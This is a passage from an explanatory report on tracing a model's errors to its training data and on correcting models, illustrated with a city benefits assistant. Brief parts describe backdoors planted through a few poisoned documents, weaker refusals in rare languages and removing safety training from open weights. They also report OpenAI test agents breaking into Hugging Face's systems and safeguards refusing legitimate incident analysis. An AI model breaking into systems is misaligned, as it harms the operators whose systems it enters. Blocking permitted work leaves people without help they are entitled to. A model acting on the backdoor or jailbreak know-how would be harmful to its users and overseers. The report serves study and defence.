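Ai2 used OLMoTrace to investigate an error by one of its own models, OLMo 2 13B, which wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* reports that Ai2 traced the claim to the post-training data. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that it came from fine-tuning examples. These examples were partly written by a model, and that process introduced the mentions of a cutoff date.

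For the next model, OLMo 2 32B, Ai2's engineers removed the instructions that mentioned a cutoff date. They also removed such mentions from the preferred answers in a second dataset, used to teach the model which of two answers is better. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) names the new versions of both datasets, so outsiders can check the deletions.

The evidence linking the false date to text in the training data is convincing, but the repair does not establish that the text caused the error, because the new model was larger and Ai2 changed other parts of the post-training at the same time. The release post also gives no figures for how often either model's answers contained the false date.

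*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes an error closer to the benefits case. A small model's answer included the claim that international students in Australia could qualify for Medicare, the public health scheme, after living there for a certain time. They generally cannot, and they must hold separate health cover as a visa condition. Google's Gemini had generated the training data, which contained the same false rule with a period of 12 months. The model's answer had a different period, so searching the data for the answer's exact words might have missed the source.

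### Why a match does not prove cause

Liu and colleagues warn against reading OLMoTrace's results as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it. The tool matches wording, and different documents often share wording by chance. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a short biography of himself. It falsely wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace returned documents with phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none was about Willison.

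Even a match on the right subject can mislead, because it shows only that a model could have memorised the answer. Anthropic studied how Claude adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to a calculation inside the model. GeekWire reports that Ai2 found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in its own training data and suggested that a model might simply have repeated it. An investigator could check whether a model can add by asking for sums that don't appear in its training data.

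Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests of how well tools could find the original of a code passage after its variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival tool on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how high each tool ranked the true source.

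Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how much less likely an answer would be if one document had been missing from training:

Δ ≈ (1/n) · g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here n is the number of training documents, and Δ is the estimated rise in the model's loss on the answer. The loss is larger when the model finds the text less likely. Each g is a gradient, a list of how the loss would change with each weight, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document probably made the answer more likely as well. A document can therefore score highly without sharing any phrases with the answer.

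The size of the calculation makes this difficult. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 32 billion weights it would contain about 10²¹ numbers. The method also needs a gradient for each of billions of documents. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Faster approximations exist, and *TRAK* (2023) tests one on "fact tracing", the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. However, the benchmark it uses counts a document as correct if it expresses the fact, whether or not the document influenced the model.

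### Rerunning part of the training

The most direct test is to train the model with and without the document and compare the results. Almost no one can afford to repeat the whole run, but if a developer publishes checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), other people can restart from a point near the end.

Ai2 describes an experiment of this kind on Olmo. Researchers restarted training at early, middle and late stages and inserted new facts about every 100 steps, leaving the rest of each batch unchanged. The model's confidence in a fact jumped when the fact appeared in training, faded as training went on, and jumped again at the next mention. The model learned a fact quickly when the wording was repeated exactly, but forgot it faster than when the wording varied.

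Someone investigating the benefits answer could restart Olmo from a checkpoint, train one copy on last year's page and another on unrelated text of the same length, and compare how likely each copy is to answer €1,800. They would have to repeat this several times, because even an irrelevant change to the data can shift a model's answers slightly.

The result of a check also depends on which questions the model is asked. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compares models whose training text was the same, except that for some it included false statements about which city was a capital. A model could give the false answer to every direct question but act on it in only a minority of decisions. It could also answer correctly and then make the wrong decision. A benefits model might likewise state the right income limit when asked and still wrongly tell someone earning €1,950 that she doesn't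 qualify.

### Why users must still trust the developer

All these methods assume that the published data is the data the developer used. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) argues that users cannot confirm this. The paper compares fully open models, which it calls fully transparent, with closed models and open-source software.

| | Closed model | Fully transparent model | Open-source software |
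|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | That the service runs the advertised model, that its training was safe, and that updates won't change its behaviour | That the weights came from the published data and code, and that the data hides no sabotage | Little in principle; in practice, the build tools, outside components and the thoroughness of reviewers |
| What users can check | Answers to test questions | File hashes, code, data and weights; part of the training, approximately | The code, and whether it produces the same program |
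| What a dishonest developer must do | Avoid suspicious answers and pass any required audits | Also hide changes to the data, code or weights from inspectors | Make harmful code look harmless, or hide it in the build process |

A sceptical user can often rebuild a program, such as the Linux kernel, and compare the result bit for bit with the developer's copy. The few organisations that can afford to repeat a language model's training would almost certainly get different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer was dishonest.

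Reading the training data isn't enough to rule out sabotage, because there is too much data and sabotage can be very small. Willison cites a study by Anthropic in which 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Even if an inspector found such documents, the developer could say that a stranger had put them on the web. Training data written by another model adds a further unknown, because the new model can pick up traits from the one that wrote the data. Ai2's false date seems to have been a harmless example of this.

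One objection to Zingg and colleagues is that openness keeps developers honest even if nobody can check everything. They answer that a small risk of detection may not deter developers much, and that users may feel safer than they should. They think official audits could also create false confidence, because a government could inspect one dataset and approve a model that the developer had trained on different data.

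Their argument is strong against a developer who wants to deceive. It matters less in the benefits case, where the likely cause is an outdated page and the developer has little reason to hide it. If an investigator finds the page in the published data and the model repeats an unusual phrase from it, that is good evidence that the model was trained on that text or a copy of it. Failing to find the page is weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because an honest developer may have published the wrong version of a dataset or left out a part it had no right to share.

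### How rounding makes training runs diverge

The rounding that makes a hosted model's answers vary also affects its training. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice, and both fours disappear. In the second, it adds the fours first and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but they also round, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits.

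At each training step, the processors add up gradients from many examples and use the total to adjust the weights. The order of addition depends on the type and number of processors, and a different order can give slightly different weights. Each step starts from the weights left by the last, so the difference can grow. After tens of thousands of steps, two models trained with the same data and code may score about the same on benchmarks but give different answers to a question for which each assigned nearly equal probability to its top two answers.

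Software changes have a similar effect. While training OLMo 2 32B, Ai2 moved to a newer version of PyTorch, a software library, because it ran about 20% faster. The new version calculated one part of the training objective slightly differently, and that part followed a slightly different trend after the switch. Anyone repeating the run exactly would need both versions and would need to know the step at which Ai2 switched.

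### Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a language model that avoids these differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat a step of its training on a different kind of computer and get the same result down to the last bit.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also sets rules for details that chips handle differently, such as whether to round once or twice when multiplying and then adding, and whether to treat extremely small numbers as zero. It generates random numbers using only a starting number and a position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same ones.

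The training data also has a fixed order. The software arranges it into one sequence of short passages, which stays the same however many processors are in use. Adding processors changes which one processes a passage, but not the training step at which the model learns from it.

Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. To audit a step, a volunteer's computer starts from the published files and rebuilds the passages that the 48 original processors read. It does each processor's share of the work in turn, adds the gradients in the original order and updates the weights. If the resulting hash matches the published one, the step ran as Gensyn described. The audit software runs on ordinary processors, Apple computers and consumer graphics cards.

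No volunteer is likely to check the whole run. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 Nvidia H100 processors, so a single H100 would need roughly 22 minutes for that step and more than three and a half years for all of them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps. Together, the auditors must check every step to rule out tampering. If they check a random tenth of the steps, a developer who altered just one has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

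The method made training about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch on the same processors, and calculating the hashes then took up about a fifth of the time. Training took 27.8 days, but would have taken about four at the speed the researchers measured for PyTorch.

Open-1B is also a weak model. It averaged 25.4 on ten benchmarks, while the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B, which had trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to Open-1B's smaller amount of training, which they say resulted from the slowdown and limited resources.

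This approach would not yet work for a leading model. One checkpoint of Open-1B, with the extra numbers needed to resume training, is about 16 gigabytes. At the same precision, a checkpoint of Kimi K3 would take up 28 terabytes, far more than a volunteer's computer could handle. The audit also covers only pre-training, so it would have missed Ai2's false date, which entered during post-training. RepOps is proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn's software. Zingg and colleagues consider the approach too inefficient for the largest models and too demanding for the people doing the checking.

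Researchers have proposed three ways to check a model against its training data and code. Proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps a record of the training for others to spot-check, has proved fragile. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would confirm the training mathematically without revealing the data, cost the developer too much. In attested training, a protected part of the hardware signs a record of the code, the data and the finished weights. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and so far researchers have demonstrated the method only for small models and for fine-tuning.

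A complete audit of Open-1B would prove which text the model learned from. About two-thirds of that text is general web pages, and the audit wouldn't check whether the claims on those pages are true.

### The cost of publishing training data

Novelists can search open training data for copies of their books, just as an investigator can search it for an outdated benefits page. Zingg and colleagues point out that open data gives rights holders proof that a developer used their work, and that developers who keep their data secret are harder to sue. The law is still unclear, and they report that this uncertainty has already led developers to publish less. If a lawsuit forces a developer to withdraw a model, the model's users may suffer too.

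Personal information raises a similar problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can bring up private details that would otherwise be hard to find among billions of documents. Developers can remove names and addresses before training, but the methods miss some and also delete useful text. Once other people have downloaded a dataset, the developer cannot recall it. Keeping the dataset secret protects this information only partly, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models by prompting them.

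Open training data can also help attackers. Models tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that were rare in their training, and anyone with the data can identify those languages by counting how much text there is in each. The developer can use the same counts to decide which languages need more safety training.

Some developers publish only part of their data. Nvidia, for example, withheld the Nemotron 3 data it had no right to redistribute. Another approach is to train only on text that anyone may share. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how a widely used dataset called The Pile went offline and was replaced by the Common Pile, which contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Restricting training to such text removes much of the copyright risk but also excludes material that could improve a model.

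Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on OLMoTrace, told VentureBeat that a closed developer could run the tool on its own data. Ai2 could have found and removed its false date without publishing anything. Publication lets outsiders ask questions the developer hasn't thought of or would rather not answer. Gracia's count of uncorrected laws and the Johns Hopkins study of cutoff dates both depended on publication.

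The benefits for tracing ordinary errors seem to justify publishing any training data that the developer has the right to share and that contains no private information. Detecting sabotage is a weaker reason to publish, because sabotage is hard to find even in open data.

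## Correcting a model's answers and testing the correction

Finding last year's benefits page in a model's training data may explain a wrong answer, but the assistant will keep giving €1,800 until someone changes the model or the system around it. A deployer such as the city can choose from six kinds of repair.

### Six repairs, from lightest to heaviest

The first three repairs do not change the weights. The deployer can write a new instruction in the system prompt, supply better documents through retrieval, or check each answer before the user sees it. The other three change the weights through fine-tuning, model editing (a calculated change meant to alter one fact) or retraining from corrected data.

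| Repair | Closed model, through its API | Open-weight model, through a host | Open-weight model, on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, but the developer may add its own | Yes, but the host may add its own | Yes |
| Retrieval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the developer sells it | Only if the host offers it or agrees to run the customer's version | Yes, with enough hardware |
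| Model editing | No | Only if the host agrees to run the edited weights | Yes |
| Retraining | No | No | Only with the training data and code, and a very large budget |

To fine-tune a closed model, the customer uploads examples, the developer trains a version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API. The customer can test the new version's answers but cannot examine what the training changed. The customer may also lose the version if the developer retires the base model.

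Almost no deployer can afford to retrain a model. Gensyn needed 48 processors for nearly a month to train even the weak model Open-1B. Yet Zingg and colleagues conclude that retraining may be the only robust way to remove a vulnerability from a language model, because lighter changes to the weights often don't last. They were writing about security flaws, which attackers try to restore. Nobody is trying to restore the city's old income limit, so a lighter repair is more likely to last.

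### Prompts, documents and output checks

If the city adds the current income limits to the system prompt, the change takes effect with the next question. This works for a handful of facts, but a benefits office has hundreds of limits, deadlines and exceptions, and putting them all in the prompt would lengthen every request. Someone would also have to update each one on the day it changed.

Retrieval avoids the long prompt by adding only the passages relevant to the question. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the choice of passage matters. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to choose between its original answer and the reference answer on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It picked the reference answer 33.7% of the time without a passage, 88.5% with a passage supporting the reference answer, and 14.0%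 with a passage supporting its original answer. The researchers kept only passages that clearly supported one answer, so a search engine on a real website would probably help less. Still, the result suggests that the city should delete the outdated page as well as add the new one.

If the model has the right page but reads the wrong row, the city can change what it gives the model. A short program could ask how many people live in the household, look up the matching row and give the model only that row. The program could also insert the figure into the reply and leave the model to explain the rule. The city would then be using an ordinary benefits calculator for the part that has to be exact.

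An output check compares the finished reply with an official table. It must account for the user's household, because €1,800 is the correct limit for someone who lives alone. A check that only tested whether the figure appears on the current page would approve the wrong answer to the woman who lives with her daughter. A check that blocked every reply mentioning €1,800 would also block a correct explanation that the limit has risen. When a reply is blocked, the website can show the official page or a telephone number instead.

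Zingg and colleagues point out that nobody can force people who run a model on their own computers to keep such a filter. That is a problem for a developer trying to prevent misuse, but the city runs this service itself and has good reason to keep the filter.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, trains a small addition to the weights instead of adjusting them all:

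W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a rectangular grid of numbers, and W′ is the version the model uses after training. B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W. Training adjusts only A and B. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how complicated the change can be.

Low-rank adaptation at rank r trains r(n_in + n_out) values for a matrix with n_in columns and n_out rows (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A contain 32,768 each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix contains.

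Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Training needed 350 gigabytes of processor memory, compared with 1.2 terabytes for full fine-tuning. Each customised version added about 35 megabytes to one shared copy of the original model, whereas a fully fine-tuned version would have taken up 350 gigabytes. Once an engineer has added BA to W, the model runs as fast as before. Subtracting BA restores the original weights, so a deployer that runs its own copy of the model can withdraw a correction that goes wrong.

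A small file can still have wide effects because its 65,536 trained numbers, multiplied together as BA, can shift all 16.8 million weights in the matrix. To keep the model from giving everyone the answer €2,100, the city's training examples need to include questions about other households and benefits, with their correct answers.

Fine-tuning is better suited to correcting a habit than to updating a figure. An engineer could use tables from many benefits to train the model to match households to rows, and that skill would remain useful when the limits changed. If the engineer instead trained the model to give the figure €2,100, someone would have to repeat the training and all the testing every January.

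### Editing one fact in the weights

Model editing aims to replace a single fact without further training on many examples. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced its best-known early method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalled facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They scrambled the subject's name in the input, then restored the model's internal activity one piece at a time. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single piece in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

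ROME treats a weight matrix in one of those middle layers as a lookup table. The activity that stands for the subject is the key, and multiplying it by the matrix gives a value that carries what the model associates with that subject. To change the association, ROME calculates a new matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ

Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

- W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one.
- k₁ is the key for the subject, averaged over several texts that end with its name.
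- v₁ is the value that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds it by trial and adjustment, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject.
- C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia.
- Λ is a column of numbers proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one.
- The raised T turns a column into a row.

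Multiplying the edited matrix by k₁ gives Wk₁ + (v₁ − Wk₁) = v₁, so the edited matrix now returns the new value. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row, like a LoRA addition with r = 1.

The formula also shows where side effects can come from. For any other key k, the edited matrix gives

W′k = Wk + Λ · (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk

The last part is a number that measures how much k overlaps with k₁. If they don't overlap, the number is zero and nothing changes. A related subject's key is likely to overlap, so its value shifts too. Several facts about one subject share nearly the same key, so an edit to the rent subsidy's limit for two people could disturb the limit for one person or the application deadline.

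Meng and colleagues tested ROME by planting false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL and tested each one separately. The edited model almost always rated the planted answer likelier than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it rated the true answer likelier 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Two rival methods that planted the same claim about Curie also made the model describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist.

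ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical repair tool. They also had not studied numerical knowledge, such as an income limit.

### What later tests of editing found

Many editing methods followed, and their developers often reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from lenient tests. Earlier studies often fed the model the correct answer's tokens at each step, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. They also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began with the expected "April 1st" but continued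 "ends at noon on April 2nd", which the older method would not have counted.

Yang and colleagues instead let models write complete replies to questions they had previously got wrong. Six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors in Llama-2-7b-chat. ROME corrected 58.5%, but only 41.1% when the question was reworded. These figures are for single edits, with the model restored to its original state after each one.

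A city would need to make edits one after another, as its rules changed. After 1,000 successive edits, five of the six methods got less than 3% of the edited questions right on average. The sixth, a form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5% but damaged the model's other answers. On Llama-3-8b, it got 22.9% of the edited questions right and scored 0.4% on unrelated ones. In a smaller trial of 100 edits, made in five batches of 20, each new batch undid some of the earlier corrections.

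In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison that included retrieval. Their retrieval method, SCR, keeps new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. AlphaEdit is a newer editing method designed to protect existing knowledge. The table gives their scores for a small reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

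| Method | Edited question | Rephrased question | Implied facts | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME, single edits | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| ROME, successive edits | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| AlphaEdit, successive edits | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR, single facts | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 |
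| SCR, successive facts | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

The column on implied facts covers questions whose answers follow from the new fact, such as the same relation asked in reverse. SCR did best on these too, but answered fewer than half correctly.

Successive edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. After 10 edits with ROME, the model's average accuracy on reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, had fallen by 2.7 points, and after 100 it was close to zero. AlphaEdit caused hardly any loss on these tests. With several methods, an edited model could begin its answer correctly and then return to the old fact in its written reasoning, or invent an explanation to connect the two.

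Ren and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the damage. A model's internal activity varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure how strongly an edit disturbs direction k by

R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

where c_k is the size of the edit's push in that direction, n is the number of sample inputs, and σ_k/√n is the typical size of the activity there before the edit. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest σ is about 128 million times the smallest. A push that is negligible in the strongest direction can therefore swamp the weakest.

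Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a hypothesis. A large disturbance in a direction the model barely uses might not affect its answers. For ROME, larger disturbances were associated with worse results on all four measures. For AlphaEdit, they found no significant relationship, so something else probably explains that method's poor scores on implied facts.

An edit that passes a direct test may still fail in use. Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model gives the new answer when asked directly but returns to the old one when it has to choose between them. After editing with a method called RLEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 72.5% of direct questions but chose it in 41.9% of multiple-choice questions. AlphaEdit did much better, at 79.4%. But when the input included a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit version chose the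 new one 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model. If the city edited the weights but left last year's page among its documents, the assistant could easily keep giving €1,800 as the answer.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the 1,000 new facts with different ones and then restored the first set. After that, the AlphaEdit version chose the intended answer 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% the first time. This is discouraging for anyone who needs to update figures that change every year.

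Newer methods may handle successive edits better. *HiEdit* (2026) presents a method that chooses which parts of the model to change for each fact, and reports better results than competing methods over 8,000 single edits in a row. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) still outscored the alternatives after 40 successive edits on one model, with 64.9% overall. On another model, its score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, and a benefits office could need more than 40 edits in one annual update.

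Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights and short factual questions, so it's unclear how editing would work on a model the size of Kimi K3. Ren and colleagues don't rule out editing under carefully controlled conditions, and they note that an edited model runs at its normal speed, whereas retrieval takes time to search and makes the input longer. For a city website, a slightly slower answer seems acceptable if it means leaving the weights alone. Retrieval also lets an official read the correction and remove it.

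### DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776

Supplying a document doesn't help when a model has the facts but won't discuss them. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, avoided many questions that are politically sensitive there. *R1dacted* (2025) studied refusals that come from the model itself and persist when it runs outside DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, was also tested on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1, and it gave censored responses to 13.4% of them.

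The American AI search company Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its own products. eWeek quotes Perplexity's team as writing that it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. Because the weights were public, Perplexity could fine-tune the model without DeepSeek's help. It released the result, R1 1776, for anyone to download.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity retrained R1 on topics that are censored in China. Human experts listed about 300 of these topics, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to recognise text about them. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, leaving out any with personal information. For each prompt, the team prepared a factual answer with the reasoning written out, and then trained R1 on the pairs.

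According to its model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and AI models judged how often it avoided a question or gave a sanitised reply. Perplexity reports that the model was "fully uncensored" in this sense and performed about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

Outside tests found gaps in the correction. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. It answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests at its normal precision of 16 bits per weight, but refused when they compressed it to 8 bits. The compressed version avoided ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version would discuss.

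Perplexity's customers got similar refusals through its API. An engineer at the company confirmed to the researchers that it had been running the compressed version, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Compression is a routine way to save memory and usually has little effect on benchmark scores, so a deployer could easily overlook it. The last test before release has to use the exact files and settings that the public will use.

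A developer known as xlr8harder wrote 50 requests about subjects such as China's internet censorship and put them to several models in different languages. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of the requests written in Chinese. A correction that works in English may therefore fail in another language, which matters for a city whose applicants speak several.

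Some users objected to the project itself. On Hugging Face, lzh7522, in *Ethical issue(s)*, complained that Perplexity had collected data only on topics censored in China and replaced one political bias with another. That doesn't show that any of the new answers are false, and declining to describe a well-documented event is a fault in a model meant to answer questions. But the complaint is right that Perplexity made the decisions. The company and its experts chose which topics counted as censored and which answers as factual, and "unbiased" is the company's own description of the result. Someone who didn't trust DeepSeek's judgement on Chinese politics has to trust Perplexity's or check the answers independently.

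A city that fine-tunes a model takes on the same role on a smaller scale. If it trains the assistant to discourage applications that officials consider hopeless, the assistant will present the officials' view of the rules as the rules themselves. Publishing the training examples would let outsiders see what the city taught the model. Modifying a model may also change the city's legal duties.

### Hugging Face's breach logs

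Sometimes the part that needs changing belongs to the provider. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that Hugging Face's security staff sent the evidence to leading models through commercial APIs to work out what the intruder had done. The providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because the logs contained attack code and malicious commands, which the safeguards block whoever sends them. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, for the investigation.

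OpenMined and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics give different accounts of the timing. According to OpenMined, the staff had already contained the intrusion when they encountered the refusals.

None of the usual light repairs would have been dependable. Hugging Face could have explained in its prompt that it was the victim, but an attacker could write the same thing. Hugging Face observed that the safeguards can't distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. The staff replaced the model instead, so they didn't need to edit or retrain anything. Replacing a model is also a repair, and a deployer can do it most easily if it hasn't tied its service to a single supplier.

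OpenMined proposes that providers make narrow exceptions based on verified information about who is making a request and where the data came from. It develops technology for this purpose, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its diagnosis is reasonable, because the provider had no way to check the request. An arrangement made before an emergency could supply one.

Zingg and colleagues count independence among the benefits of open weights, because nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded and can run. It also helps people with bad intentions, who can cheaply remove a model's safety training once they have the weights. The user also loses the provider's monitoring and updates. A replacement model can have its own faults. OpenMined cites an analysis by Stanford HAI and DigiChina which found that censorship in Chinese models is often fairly easy to remove, though deeper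 biases may remain. Such biases probably matter little for reading attack logs, but for an assistant that advises the public, the deployer would have to repeat all its tests on the new model.

### Testing the corrected benefits assistant

Given the evidence on editing, the city has good reason to correct its documents first. It deletes last year's page from the collection the assistant searches and gives every remaining page a start and end date, so the search returns only rules in force. A short program then passes the model the row that matches the applicant's household. None of this changes the weights, so the city could do it with a closed model, a hosted open-weight model or one on its own servers.

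The testers then write 300 new questions instead of reusing the 400 from the first test. Staff looked at those 400 while making the repair, so it may work only for those particular wordings. The testers enter the new questions on the public website, as before, and find no errors.

A perfect score on 300 questions doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

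p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of questions. With 1,000 similar questions a month, the assistant could still be giving about ten people a wrong limit. The city would need about 3,000 questions without an error to bring the bound down to 0.1%. As in the first test, repeating the same few wordings would weaken the result.

The test does show that the repair made a difference, because an assistant that was still wrong 9% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering all 300 independent questions correctly.

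The mix of questions matters as much as the number. Some should ask for the limit directly and others use everyday words, such as "help with my rent". The testers should also include questions that require the assistant to apply the rule, because even SCR got fewer than half of the implied facts right in Ren and colleagues' tests. A question such as "I earn €1,950 and live with my daughter. Can I apply?" is closer to what the applicant needed to know than a question about the limit. If people use the site in several languages, the testers need enough questions in each language to get a separate result for it.

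The city also has to check whether the repair caused new errors elsewhere. The new program might use the rent-subsidy row to answer heating-allowance questions, or fail when a household has seven people. The testers ask the assistant 500 questions about other benefits before the repair and the same 500 afterwards, then count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Suppose 12 answers became wrong and 8 became right. If the repair had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so this result is weak evidence of harm. If 15 became wrong and only 2 became right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 400 tests, and the city should hold back the repair until it knows why. Because a hosted model's answers can vary without any repair, the testers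 should also run the old system twice to see how many answers change.

Someone still has to read the answers that became wrong after the correction, even when the totals look harmless. Twelve mistakes scattered across topics may be ordinary variation, but if all twelve are about the heating allowance, they probably have one cause. One error that leads people to miss a deadline can also matter more than several clumsy explanations.

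The results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. The city should repeat both sets of questions when it changes the prompt or the documents, when the host announces a new version of the model, and each January when the limits change. Monthly measurements would help catch unannounced changes.

People who already received the wrong limit also need to be told the correct one. If the city kept its log, it can search for replies that gave €1,800 as the limit for households of two and find the woman's conversation. If the log or the benefits office has her contact details, the city can tell her that she qualifies. Otherwise it would have to publish a correction where the assistant's users are likely to see it.

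## Getting the developer to correct a model

The city stopped its assistant from choosing the wrong row by giving the model one row at a time. The model still has the fault, and if the model is closed, only its developer can remove it. Unlike the city, the woman who asked about the rent subsidy can't change the assistant's documents or instructions, so she has to report the answer, wait for a reply and check whether anything has changed.

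### Reporting a wrong answer

Her first report should go to the city, because the developer can't see which page the assistant found. She can send the question, the answer, the time and a link to the official page with the right limit. If the city finds that the model misread a correct page, it can send the case to the developer, adding the model version, the full input and its test results, which she doesn't have. An engineer there can then run the same input.

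A developer that replies "we have fixed this" should also state what it changed and when. The city can then compare its monthly measurements from before and after that date, and test the model with new questions as it did after its own repair.

ChatGPT's users can also click a thumbs-down button. OpenAI has used these votes in training, so a vote may influence a later version of the model, but it doesn't identify the false figure or supply the right one.

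A report to one company may never reach others whose models have the same fault. Longpre, who co-wrote the safe-harbour proposal for testers, also co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which found that flaw reporting was far less developed for AI than for software security. The paper proposed three changes. People who find flaws would report them in a standard format, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue people who report them in good faith. A shared system would pass each report on to everyone whose product might be affected.

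Such a system would be especially useful for open-weight models, because a fault in one model's weights could affect every service that runs it. Closed models can also share faults, since their developers train them on many of the same web pages.

However, if many companies receive instructions for defeating a safeguard, an attacker may get them before all the companies have acted. Reporting that a model gives an outdated income limit poses no such danger, but no developer can investigate every false sentence its model writes. A city that can show 35 wrong answers out of 400, even though the correct page was in the input each time, gives the developer a stronger reason to investigate than someone with one screenshot.

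### How OpenAI handles false statements about people

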